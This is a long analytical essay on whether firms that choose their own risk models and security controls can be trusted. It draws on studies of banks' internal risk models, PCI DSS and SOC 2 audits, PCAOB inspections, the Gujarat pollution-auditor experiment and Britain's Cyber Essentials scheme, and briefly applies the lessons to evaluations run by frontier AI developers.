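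A bank's depositors have the same thin cushion of capital whether its model understates risk through dishonesty or honest error. The two cases need different remedies, because threatening to punish dishonesty does little to prevent honest errors.

It also helps to explain how approved models could be so inaccurate. Supervisors were checking hundreds of models one at a time, and each model covered so few defaults that it took years to tell bias from bad luck. Supervisors also did not see interest rates. They would easily have noticed a sudden cut in estimates for existing borrowers, but the banks made no such cut. The gap was smaller for borrowers with a public credit rating, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's estimate, but only 0.1 per cent of the companies had one.

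More freedom seems to have led banks to understate their risk more. Some banks estimated only the probability of default, while others also estimated how much they would lose in a default. The second group tended to report lower risk weights and suffer higher losses, but there were too few data to establish this firmly. In the last three years of the study, however, the first group underestimated the probability of default more than the second did, perhaps because it was the only estimate they controlled and so the only one they could make too optimistic.

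### American banks judging the same borrower

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential reports on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Fifteen banks had to report their estimates every quarter, and Plosser and Santos compared each estimate with the median for the same loan.

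One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median and another's 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital tended to be more optimistic. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with an estimated probability of default 0.07 points lower on average. Over whole portfolios, the estimates of banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by up to about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

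Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time and found that its estimates fell, relative to its peers', when its capital fell. This change can't be explained by some banks always being bolder than others, and therefore holding less capital and worrying less about borrowers. The pattern was stronger for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know little. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that those banks set prices using information they had left out of the estimates.

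This study compares banks' estimates with the median of a few banks, which may itself be wrong, while the German study checks them against actual defaults. In both studies, banks short of capital reported lower risk, but the results differ on which loans were most affected. German banks underestimated risk most on the safest loans, whereas in America the influence of capital was strongest on risky ones. Both sets of researchers explain their result by the shape of the same formula. The German explanation is that a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital on a safe loan, and the American one is that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the comparisons differ, but an explanation that fits either result is weak evidence of motive. The link with scarce capital is much better evidence because it appears in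 both countries.

Disagreement between banks is not always a sign of abuse. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces it to differences in credit models and private information as well as incentives. When two firms reach different answers, an auditor has reason to ask why, but the firms may have a good explanation.

### Trading losses that banks said would be rare

Banks also use their own models for the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. Each day a bank states its value at risk, the amount that its losses should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank's capital requirement is a multiple of this figure. Losses above the stated amount are called exceptions, and anyone with the daily results can count them.

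Regulators raise the multiple for a bank that has too many exceptions in a year. The multiple is 3 for up to four exceptions, 3.4 for five, and 4 for ten or more, according to a presentation by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng.

Suppose a bank's honest estimate of its risk is €100 million, which requires €300 million of capital. If it states €60 million instead, it needs only €180 million. If it then has enough exceptions to get the highest multiple, it needs €240 million, still less than if it had told the truth. On the multiple alone, a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter gains even if it is caught, though supervisors can also impose closer scrutiny, which adds to its costs.

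*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, an exception being a day when losses exceed the bank's reported risk figure. The average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 in the crisis years from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. An auditor who looked only at the average for the whole period, 0.54, would have been satisfied. Yet the banks overstated their risk in quiet years, and losses exceeded the reported figures more than twice as often as they should have during the crisis, when depositors and governments most needed those figures.

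Markets were volatile in those years, and many models built in good faith failed. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at which banks' models failed most, after allowing for conditions common to all banks in each quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the average. The bank's need to save capital is a more likely explanation than a decline in its modelling skill just as capital ran short.

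They also compared banks on either side of the threshold where the multiple begins to rise. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while one with five has already incurred much of the extra compliance cost. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. If model quality does not change abruptly between the fourth and fifth exceptions, incentives must explain much of the jump. Worse models may explain some of it, since banks with more past exceptions forecast less accurately on average.

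According to *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, banks report lower risk on their loans when they have more risk in their trading, especially when capital is tight. An auditor who examines one model at a time can also miss this connection. Sizova has tried to work out in theory how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together so that banks gain by reporting truthfully. The €100 million calculation shows why the two have to be set together.

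### A floor under the banks' own calculations

Regulators still let banks use their own models but have limited how much this can reduce the capital a bank must hold. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on an "output floor", under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard calculation would give.

A bank with €1 billion of company loans, all with a standard weight of 100 per cent, needs €80 million of capital under the standard calculation, at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. If the bank's own models put the average weight at 50 per cent, it needs only €40 million without a floor. With the floor, it must use at least €725 million of risk-weighted assets, so it needs €58 million. If its models put the average weight at 80 per cent, it would need €64 million and the floor would make no difference.

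The floor works even if no one finds out whether the model is wrong, which is its great advantage after the German experience. The supervisor needs only the standard calculation and a multiplication. The drawback is that the same floor applies to an honest bank with very safe loans and a bank with an optimistic model. If the 50 per cent was accurate, the honest bank must hold €18 million more capital than its risk justifies, and it may replace some safe loans with riskier ones that pay better and need no extra capital. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a very low estimate in one portfolio can still offset a cautious one in another.

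The European Union is introducing the floor in steps. It began at 50 per cent in 2025, stands at 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. At 55 per cent, the bank in the example would need €44 million, only €4 million more than under its own models. Britain has postponed the floor's introduction to January 2027. So almost nine years after the agreement, European banks still have much of the freedom that the floor is supposed to limit.

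A baseline of mandatory controls also limits what a firm can gain from a convenient risk assessment. A payroll company could choose its own controls above the baseline, but understating its risks would save it at most the cost of the controls it avoided above the baseline.

### Online platforms and their own benchmarks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits in another field where much of the law is open to interpretation. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an audit every year. The auditor gives reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels, and issues an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports came out in late 2024.

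Some parts of the law are easy to audit, such as whether a platform has a public archive of advertisements. The duty to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" is harder to audit, because the law does not give a number of hours. The Commission's rules for these audits require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, so the auditor is responsible for the criteria but starts from figures the platform chose.

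Suppose one platform regards three days as timely and another regards 24 hours as timely. If both take two days and each auditor adopts its client's benchmark, the first platform passes and the second fails. Judging each firm by its own benchmark is the lenient measure of success, but here it gives the firm with the stricter benchmark the worse report. A reader could correct for this only by finding and comparing both benchmarks.

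The Commission does not have to accept an auditor's opinion. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The audits did not start that case, since the Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. The threat of such an investigation gives a platform a reason not to choose an absurd benchmark, but a weaker reason not to choose a merely generous one.

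### Plans that reduced pollution

The banking studies might suggest that firms always abuse this kind of freedom. Research on factories shows that they don't.

In the 1990s, more than a dozen American states required plants that used toxic chemicals to study their own production and write a plan for using or releasing less. This was a very loose process criterion, since the states set neither the methods nor the amount and in general did not compel a plant to carry out its plan. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data on some 31,000 plants. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more, with a difference of roughly 30 per cent, and did more to prevent pollution at its source. The effect faded after about six years.

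A plausible reason is that factories pay for their chemicals, so some of what they release is wasted money, and a compulsory study shows managers savings they had not looked for. This would also explain why the effect fades, since the cheap improvements run out. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the reporting may have been optimistic, like that found in banks. But the plants elsewhere reported to the same national register, and an ordinary habit of under-reporting would affect both groups.

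Studies of ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, have had similar results. It is also a process criterion, and firms set their own objectives. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,700 American plants and found that certified plants complied better with environmental law. Conscientious plants may be more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments have a limited ability to correct for unmeasured differences. They suggest that the standard works because a certificate improves a plant's reputation, which makes certification worth the money.

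A plant can also improve its reputation by getting the certificate and changing little else. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that certified plants differed in how far they had made the standard part of daily work, although all of them had passed an audit. The plants that had done so thoroughly had better environmental performance. Certified plants can therefore improve on average even when some of them improve little.

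### When firms used the freedom well

Factories and banks had similar freedom to choose their controls, but they differed mostly in how much they gained from a convenient answer. A German bank that lowered a risk estimate immediately reduced the capital it had to hold, and the depositors and taxpayers who bore the risk had no say. A factory that wrote an empty plan saved a few weeks of a manager's time but kept wasting chemicals. One should expect firms to choose good controls when those controls also save them money, and poor ones when the savings come from protecting other people less.

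Pressure also affects which controls a firm chooses. The trading banks were cautious from 2002 to 2006, and an auditor could have praised their models in good faith, but the models became unreliable when capital was scarce. A clean record from comfortable years is therefore poor evidence of how a firm will choose when it is short of money or losing to a competitor.

The third condition is whether an outsider can compare the firm's answer with another. Estimates were better where a public rating existed and worse for private companies. In banking, even this comparison took many years and tens of thousands of loans, because the supervisor had no second estimate when it approved a model.

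A frontier AI developer probably resembles the bank more than the factory, because a finding that a model is dangerous can delay a release and many of the people at risk are not customers. But a serious accident could also ruin the developer, and the evidence from banking does not show how heavily the developer's managers weigh that risk.

Data of the same kind could settle the question. Two evaluators, one paid by the developer and one not, could estimate the same risk in the same model before release, much as several American banks judged the same borrower. A developer could also record its estimates for models it doesn't plan to release alongside those for models it wants to sell. Outsiders could then check whether the second set is more optimistic, as they did with the two kinds of German loan. The estimates would have to cover events frequent enough to check, such as how often a safeguard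 will fail in the first three months of use. There are only a few frontier developers, so counting disasters would provide little evidence, but each developer could make hundreds of these predictions a year.

Researchers could also look for a figure that shows what a developer believes when it is not talking to an auditor, as an interest rate does for a lender. If a company tells its safety reviewer that a model cannot work unsupervised for a day, and tells customers in the same month that it can, one of the statements needs correcting.

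## Whether auditors can tell a sufficient control from a weak one

German supervisors approved banks' risk models, yet many of those models underestimated the risk of default. Auditors of self-selected controls face much the same task. A clean report gives outsiders assurance only if the auditor is allowed to reject a control as insufficient, knows enough to recognise a weak one, and is independent enough to tell the client.

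### How the card industry examines a customised control

The payroll company protects its eight-character passwords with a lockout and a secret key in a tamper-resistant device. If it could switch to 12 characters but prefers not to, it has to use the customised approach and show that no attacker can verify a guessed password.

According to Goodspeed's *PCI DSS v4.0* (2022), a company that plans to customise must tell its assessor early. It must then use a controls matrix to describe the lockout and the key, explain how they meet the objective, report its own tests of them, and say how it will keep them working. According to GuidePoint Security's *PCI DSS 4.0*, the company may use any format that includes all this information.

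The company also writes a targeted risk analysis, which must show that its controls protect at least as well as the 12-character rule would. The standard calls the harmful event under analysis the "mischief", which here would be a thief working out an employee's password. According to WithPCI's reproduction of the requirement, senior managers must approve the documents, and the company must repeat the analysis at least every 12 months.

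Each customised control is different, so the standard has no ready-made tests for them and the assessor devises his own. He might enter wrong passwords until an account locks, then ask who can unlock it and how they verify a caller's identity. He might search the backups for a copy of the key. He reports the controls, his tests and their results.

The controls could pass all of these tests and still be too weak. Suppose a thief takes over the login server for a week instead of just copying the password file. The key stays in its device, but the server constantly sends that device passwords to check, and the thief can send his guesses too. The lockout applies only at the login page, so it doesn't stop him. If the device answers 1,000 requests a second, he can try about 600 million passwords in the week, which is enough to guess the kind people usually choose. An assessor who doesn't know about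 this attack won't ask whether the device limits the number of requests. He will confirm that it works and pass the company.

Comparing the company's controls with the rule makes the assessor's job somewhat easier, because he only has to decide whether they are as good as 12-character passwords, not how secure is secure enough. Even that is hard to judge. If the company used 12-character passwords without the secret key, a thief with a copy of the password file could guess much faster on his own machines, but the passwords would be longer. Which arrangement is safer depends on how the staff choose their passwords and how long an intruder stays unnoticed, and the assessor can only estimate both.

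The company and the assessor may well disagree about whether a control is sufficient, and GuidePoint Security foresaw "unavoidable differences of opinion". Under the standard, they should work together until they agree that the control fully meets the objective. The company therefore can't pass until it has convinced the assessor, but its engineers also have time to wear the assessor down.

### Independence, and what a firm may not customise

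An assessor who helped to design or install a customised control may not devise the tests for it or assess it. But according to Goodspeed, another employee of the same assessment company may do the assessment if the company keeps the two jobs separate and avoids conflicts of interest. That employee then has to judge a colleague's design, and rejecting it would embarrass their employer. The Council discourages this situation by warning that a firm that needs an assessor to design its controls may be a poor candidate for the customised approach, since it may struggle to maintain those controls.

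In its June 2026 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council says suitable firms have a dedicated risk management function and the staff to design, test and maintain their own controls. Their documents must also justify the controls without relying on unwritten background. If something is missing, the assessor may be unable to confirm that the control is in place. This discourages assessors from filling gaps with an engineer's spoken explanation, however persuasive.

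The assessment company Schellman points out that firms that assess themselves are not allowed to use customised controls. The Council therefore doesn't let a firm be the only judge of whether a control it designed is good enough.

Some requirements can't be customised, even with an assessor. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* gives the example of requirement 3.3.1, which forbids firms to store sensitive authentication data, such as the three-digit code on the back of a card, once the payment has been authorised. Deleting the codes is safer than keeping them behind even excellent encryption, because thieves can't steal a code the firm no longer has. It is hard to think of a better control, and a fixed rule has little disadvantage where one measure is plainly best for everybody.

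### What the SOC 2 accountant has to judge

The accountant who writes a SOC 2 report also has to judge whether controls are sufficient, but the test is mainly whether they give reasonable assurance that the company will honour its own commitments to its customers. So the accountant has to consider what could cause the company to break a commitment, and whether the controls would prevent it.

Suppose the payroll company has promised that only authorised staff can see salary data, and it reviews access once a year. One accountant may accept this because managers are supposed to close a leaver's account on the last day of work. Another may call the design unsuitable because, if a manager forgets, the account could stay open for almost a year. Both have applied the same criterion, but they disagree about how often managers forget and how much risk "reasonable assurance" allows, which the criteria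 don't specify as a number.

A card-industry assessor can compare the control with a printed rule, but this accountant has only the promise and his professional judgement. He can also avoid the question of whether the control is sufficient without leaving an obvious gap in his file. If he tests whether each control on the company's own list operated, he will have pages of results to report. A reader will find it hard to tell whether he also considered what the list lacked, because the report describes these tests in far more detail than the reasons for accepting the design.

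So both schemes give the examiner the authority to reject a control. The largest body of evidence on how well examiners use that authority comes from the auditors of listed companies.

### Inspections of American auditors

American listed companies must maintain controls over their financial reporting, such as a second signature on large payments, but they largely choose these controls themselves. At the bigger companies, the auditor of the accounts also gives an opinion on the controls, including their design. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of audits. Its most serious findings, which appear in Part I.A of its reports, concern audits in which the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for an opinion on the accounts or the controls.

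The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that 46 per cent of audits inspected across all firms had such a finding in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024. The combined rate for the four largest firms was lower, at 26 per cent in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four in 2025. That year the rate was 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, both smaller firms. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that nine of 27 Grant Thornton audits had findings, mainly about how the firm had tested controls or figures for items such as revenue and inventory.

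The drop to 8 per cent has drawn suspicion. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), calculates that the rate in 2025 would have been 17 per cent if it had followed the trend since 2022, and 14 per cent if it had followed the trend since 2023. The PCAOB had issued a press release and a staff study about the previous year's improvement, and the article calls it strange that it said nothing about a much larger one. EY, one of the four firms, credits its spending on technology, data analysis and staff. Either better auditing or more lenient inspection could have produced the lower rate, and finding out which would require checking the inspectors' work.

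The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than these rates suggest. The rates also combine failings in auditing the accounts with failings in auditing the controls. A finding means that the auditor did too little work to justify the opinion, which may still have been correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led the company to restate its accounts.

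The Center represents the audit profession, and its figure is weaker evidence about controls than about accounts. A company that doesn't require a second signature on large payments can still have accurate accounts in a year when nobody steals. The weak control would not lead to a restatement, but a shareholder who relied on the auditor's opinion that it was effective would still have been misled.

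The inspections show that auditors often signed off without enough evidence, even with professional training, detailed standards and a regulator reading their files. They don't measure how many weak controls auditors accept, but an auditor who hasn't collected the evidence is unlikely to notice a subtle flaw in a control's design.

### British reviewers who disagreed with departments

The British government can make a more direct comparison because its departments rate their own security against the outcome-based Cyber Assessment Framework and independent reviewers then rate it again. Before 2023, departments assessed themselves against minimum standards and nobody checked their answers. From those answers, the government estimated that 25 per cent of its organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) calls the data limited and subjective.

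In the first year of the new scheme, GovAssure, 35 organisations assessed 72 computer systems they considered critical to their most important services. Reviewers examined 58 of them. According to the National Audit Office, the results showed that departments had "largely overestimated" their resilience, and that the least mature departments had done so most. Several basic controls were weak across government, including tracking equipment, monitoring for intruders and planning the response to an attack. In April 2024 officials told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

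Reviewers working with an outcome-based framework can find controls insufficient, and did so in departments that had judged their own controls to be better. The weakest departments were the most optimistic, which fits the worry about small firms choosing their own controls. People who don't know what good monitoring looks like tend not to notice that they lack it. Australia will pilot checks on its departments' answers because of the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment", according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

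These results can't be used to work out how many weak controls the reviewers missed. Someone would have to attack a sample of the systems they approved to find out. The reviews also covered only a small part of the government's critical systems, and departments chose which ones to put forward, usually between one and three each. The scheme excluded old "legacy" systems, on the grounds that many of the recommended controls wouldn't apply to them, so the reviews couldn't catch weak controls there. Departments had at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and rated 63 of them as having both a high likelihood and a high impact of something going wrong.

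Under *Stage 4* (2026), the Government Cyber Unit's guidance for reviewers, reviewers decide whether to accept a department's claim that it has an alternative control in place of one of the framework's indicators. They accept the claim if they find the justification reasonable and the evidence adequate, and they give their reasons either way. They then rate the outcome as a whole, using "expert judgement", and may depart from the usual scoring if they explain why. They read documents and interview staff, and they may ask for a demonstration of a technical control but aren't required to.

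The reviewer discusses the draft report with the department and, if necessary, should "iterate through new versions until both you and the organisation agree". This is a sensible way to remove factual mistakes, but it also lets a department that dislikes its rating argue against it, much as firms in the card industry can argue with their assessors. The final report leaves out the reviewer's reasons for accepting or rejecting a particular alternative control, although his comments on the wider outcome should mention that control.

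The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) relies on the first year's results and concedes that the target of making the whole public sector resilient to known attacks by 2030 is not achievable. By publishing this, the government showed that it had at least not used the reviews to flatter itself. It also had an unusual reason to want to find weaknesses, because it owns the systems and suffers if they fail. A company that commissions an audit to satisfy its customers has more to gain from a favourable report.

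### What happened when auditors no longer depended on the plant

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such incentives matter. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there have had to commission a yearly audit of their emissions, choosing the auditor and paying the fee themselves. The safeguards were strict on paper. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

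In practice, the audit market had adapted to what factories wanted. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements in their reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The other factories continued as before. For the chosen half:

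- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

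Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of the audits wrongly put a pollution reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80 per cent, and auditors reported pollution levels 50 to 70 per cent higher. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying it.

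Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the chosen half of factories than in the other half, and the dirtiest factories had cut theirs the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these factories risked the most if auditors reported their emissions honestly.

A pollution limit is about as clear as a criterion can be, yet the experiment shows that clarity alone doesn't produce honest reports. Even when the limit is plainly 100 and the true level is 200, a factory can hire an auditor who reports 95 without taking the measurement. This weakens one of the arguments for prescriptive lists.

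It is harder to say which part of the reform worked, because the factories chosen for it got every part at once. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforce one another. For example, higher pay without checks would leave room for bribes, and checks would do less if auditors could still win business by being lenient. They also warn that the result may not hold in other industries or countries.

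Gujarat's auditors only had to measure and report honestly, but an auditor of self-selected controls must also judge correctly whether the controls are sufficient. Random assignment and central payment would work the same way for both kinds of auditor. Repeat checks would be harder, because two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, while two honest, competent assessors may disagree about the payroll company's secret key. A regulator could still send a second assessor to a sample of firms and look for auditors who accept controls much more often than their colleagues do. If all the auditors are too lenient, this comparison wouldn't show it, and the regulator would need cases where it already knows the answer, such as a test company with a planted weakness.

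### The dispute over quick SOC 2 reports

In 2026 a dispute over SOC 2 reports raised the question of whether some auditors had examined the controls at all. Delve was one of the software companies that had begun to collect the evidence for these reports automatically and to promise clients a result in days, when the work used to take months. In March an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026, *Delve*), accused the company of faking evidence and writing the conclusions for audit firms that signed whatever they received.

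These are allegations, and IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises both sides. The writer claims that conclusions existed before the audit period ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews or logging. Delve denies this, saying that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what the writer calls pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates.

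Part of the accusation rests on leaked drafts. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a page by another vendor, repeats the claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used identical templates. Even if the count is correct, it is weak evidence, since reputable audit firms also reuse their wording, and small software companies on the same cloud service have similar controls. The claim that conclusions were written before the audit period ended would be much more serious. An accountant can't know in April whether a control will work through June, so a conclusion written in April would be worthless even if everyone was honest.

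A report produced quickly can still be good. Software can read a company's settings every hour, which is a better test of whether a control operated than an accountant looking at 25 screenshots once a year. Software helps less in judging whether the controls are well designed, because someone still has to understand the business and consider which risks the controls don't address. If the price and deadline allow for only a few hours of an accountant's time, the accountant will probably skip that work.

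The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights argues that Delve didn't invent the underlying problem, though the allegations suggest that it may have reproduced it on an industrial scale. Part of the problem is that software companies can bring audit firms a steady flow of clients. An auditor who rejects one company's controls loses one fee, but if the auditor becomes known for rejecting controls, the software company may send the next hundred clients elsewhere. This is the same arrangement as in Gujarat, except that the software company acts as a middleman. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* cites an April 2026 article in an accountants' journal that names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence in such partnerships. KPMG competes with the cheaper firms, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its motives.

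### An invented example with 100 firms

Letting firms choose their own controls serves readers better than a prescribed list only if auditors are good enough at telling sufficient controls from weak ones. An example with invented numbers shows how good they must be. Suppose that 100 firms want a clean report, that 60 have sufficient controls and 40 don't, and that all 60 pass.

In the first case, the firms choose their own controls. The auditor's catch rate is the share of weak firms that he fails. With a catch rate of 30 per cent, he fails 12 of the 40 weak firms and passes the other 28. That means 88 firms pass, and 60 of them, or 68 per cent, have sufficient controls. With a catch rate of 80 per cent, he passes only eight weak firms, so 68 firms pass, and 60 of them, or 88 per cent, have sufficient controls.

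Suppose instead that the standard is a list of required controls, and that 15 of the 40 weak firms have a weakness the list doesn't cover. Those 15 pass however careful the auditor is. The other 25 lack a listed control, which is easy to see, so the auditor catches 95 per cent of them. About 76 firms pass, and 79 per cent of those have sufficient controls. A pass is therefore more reliable than one from the auditor who catches 30 per cent of weak firms, but less reliable than one from the auditor who catches 80 per cent.

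The two systems are equally good when they fail the same number of weak firms. The list covers 25 of the 40 weak firms, and the auditor catches 95 per cent of those, so an audit against the list catches 25/40 × 0.95, or about 59 per cent, of weak firms. Free choice informs the reader better only if the auditor catches more than 59 per cent under it. This threshold depends on the share of weak firms the list covers and how reliably auditors apply the list, not on the number of good firms.

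A list may also fail good firms that use other means, like a payroll company whose short passwords really are safe. Suppose 12 of the 60 good firms do so and refuse to change. Only 48 good firms then pass, along with the same 16 or so weak ones:

| Standard and auditor | Firms that pass | Sufficient firms among them | Share sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own controls, 30% catch rate | 88 | 60 | 68% |
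| Own controls, 80% catch rate | 68 | 60 | 88% |
| List, all good firms pass | about 76 | 60 | 79% |
| List, 12 good firms fail | about 64 | 48 | 75% |

The list has become less informative, and free choice now needs a catch rate of only about 49 per cent to match it. In general, if the list catches a share *k* of the weak firms and wrongly fails a share *f* of the good ones, the catch rate that free choice needs is

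1 − (1 − *k*) / (1 − *f*)

With *k* at 0.59 and *f* at 0.2, this gives 0.49. If the list failed 59 per cent of both good and weak firms, the result would be zero, because both kinds of firm would be equally likely to get a clean report. The 12 firms could also buy the listed control. They would then pass, and the reader would be back at 79 per cent, but the firms would have paid for something they didn't need.

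An auditor who judges self-selected controls can also fail good firms, and may do so more often as he gets stricter. If the auditor who catches 80 per cent of weak firms also fails six of the 60 good ones, 62 firms pass, and 87 per cent of those have sufficient controls. For the reader, a pass is almost as reliable as it would be if all 60 good firms had passed, but six good firms have been wrongly failed.

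A reader can't infer the catch rate from the number of clean reports. The lax auditor in the example passed 88 firms out of 100. An auditor who caught 80 per cent of firms with weak controls would also pass 88 if 85 of the 100 had sufficient controls, and 97 per cent of the firms he passed would have sufficient controls. A run of clean opinions, like the 103 that HITRUST collected, could therefore come from excellent firms or from auditors who pass every firm.

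The American inspections allow a rough estimate of how much a lack of evidence could matter. Suppose an auditor with enough evidence catches 90 per cent of weak firms, and one without it catches none. If auditors lacked evidence in 39 per cent of audits, the rate across all inspected firms in 2024, they would catch 55 per cent of weak firms, slightly too few to beat the list that passes every good firm. At the Big Four's rate of 8 per cent, they would catch 83 per cent and beat it easily. The real effect is surely smaller, because an auditor who lacks evidence in one part of the file may still spot a weakness in another, and because inspectors pick the riskier audits. Even so, whether the fall to 8 per cent was genuine matters a good deal for this question.

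The card industry offers a customised approach alongside its list so that the 12 good firms that would fail on the list can pass. Suppose all 12 use it and pass, and ten of the 25 weak firms that would have failed on the list also try it, hoping to persuade the assessor. If assessors catch 30 per cent of those ten, about 83 firms pass and only 73 per cent of them are sufficient, which is worse for readers than allowing no customising and failing the 12. If assessors catch 80 per cent, the share rises to 77 per cent. The option therefore helps readers only if assessors catch more than about 54 per cent of the weak firms that try it, or if few weak firms try. The Council can't do much about assessors' ability, but it requires a risk analysis, senior approval and a file of test results, which makes the customised approach less attractive to firms that only want to save money.

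## Whether prescribed controls reduce harm and how soon they go out of date

The example with 100 firms assumed that a firm with every listed control is safer than one without. Britain is a good place to check this, because its government has promoted one short list of security controls to organisations of every kind since 2014.

### The five controls of Cyber Essentials

The scheme, Cyber Essentials, is a baseline: whatever else an organisation does, it must have these controls to get a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, describes five areas:

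- Firewalls: outsiders can reach only the services that the firm needs to expose to the internet.
- Secure configuration: computers have safe settings and run only what their job requires.
- User access: only authorised people have accounts, and each account opens only what its owner needs.
- Malware protection: the firm stops known malicious software from running.
- Security updates: the firm installs fixes for known flaws.

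For the basic certificate, the firm assesses itself, someone at board level signs the answers, and a certification body reviews them. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, held the basic certificate before it moved up to Plus, and its IT manager told the evaluators that the outside assessment found things that "weren't quite right".

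Most certified firms stop at the basic level. In the year to June 2026 the scheme issued 46,245 basic certificates and 15,185 at Plus, a fifth more than the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals. The government's total of 61,430 counts every Plus holder twice, as CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) points out. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, calculates that about 52 per cent of large employers have a certificate but only 1.4 per cent of firms with fewer than ten staff do. A ready-made list should help these smallest firms most.

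The best direct evidence for the five controls is technical. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which Such and colleagues took 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet and worked out that the controls would deal with 99 per cent of them, compared with none without the controls. In 2019 Such and colleagues examined 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one of them. The controls dealt fully with 69 per cent of these weaknesses and partly with another 29 per cent.

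These studies test whether the controls are sufficient as designed, and the list does well for its length. But the studies count weaknesses, and attackers use some far more than others. They also assume that the firm applies the controls properly, which a self-assessed certificate can't guarantee.

### Why certified firms make fewer insurance claims

In a 2024 speech, the UK's cybersecurity minister said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim, and that this proved the scheme worked. Ministers have repeated the figure ever since. An earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, put the reduction at 80 per cent compared with uncertified organisations that had the same insurance policy. Pye Tait Consulting repeats the 80 per cent figure but does not give the number of firms or claims behind it.

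Comparing firms with the same policy is fairer, but certified and uncertified firms may still differ greatly. Suppose certification does nothing, careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms, and careless firms make ten. If 95 per cent of certified firms are careful, they make 1.45 claims per 100. If only 15 per cent of uncertified firms are careful, they make 8.65. Certified firms then make 83 per cent fewer claims, even though certification prevented none. For selection alone to produce a 92 per cent difference, careless firms would have to claim more than ten times as often as careful ones. That makes selection alone a less plausible explanation of the newer figure, though it could still account for most of it.

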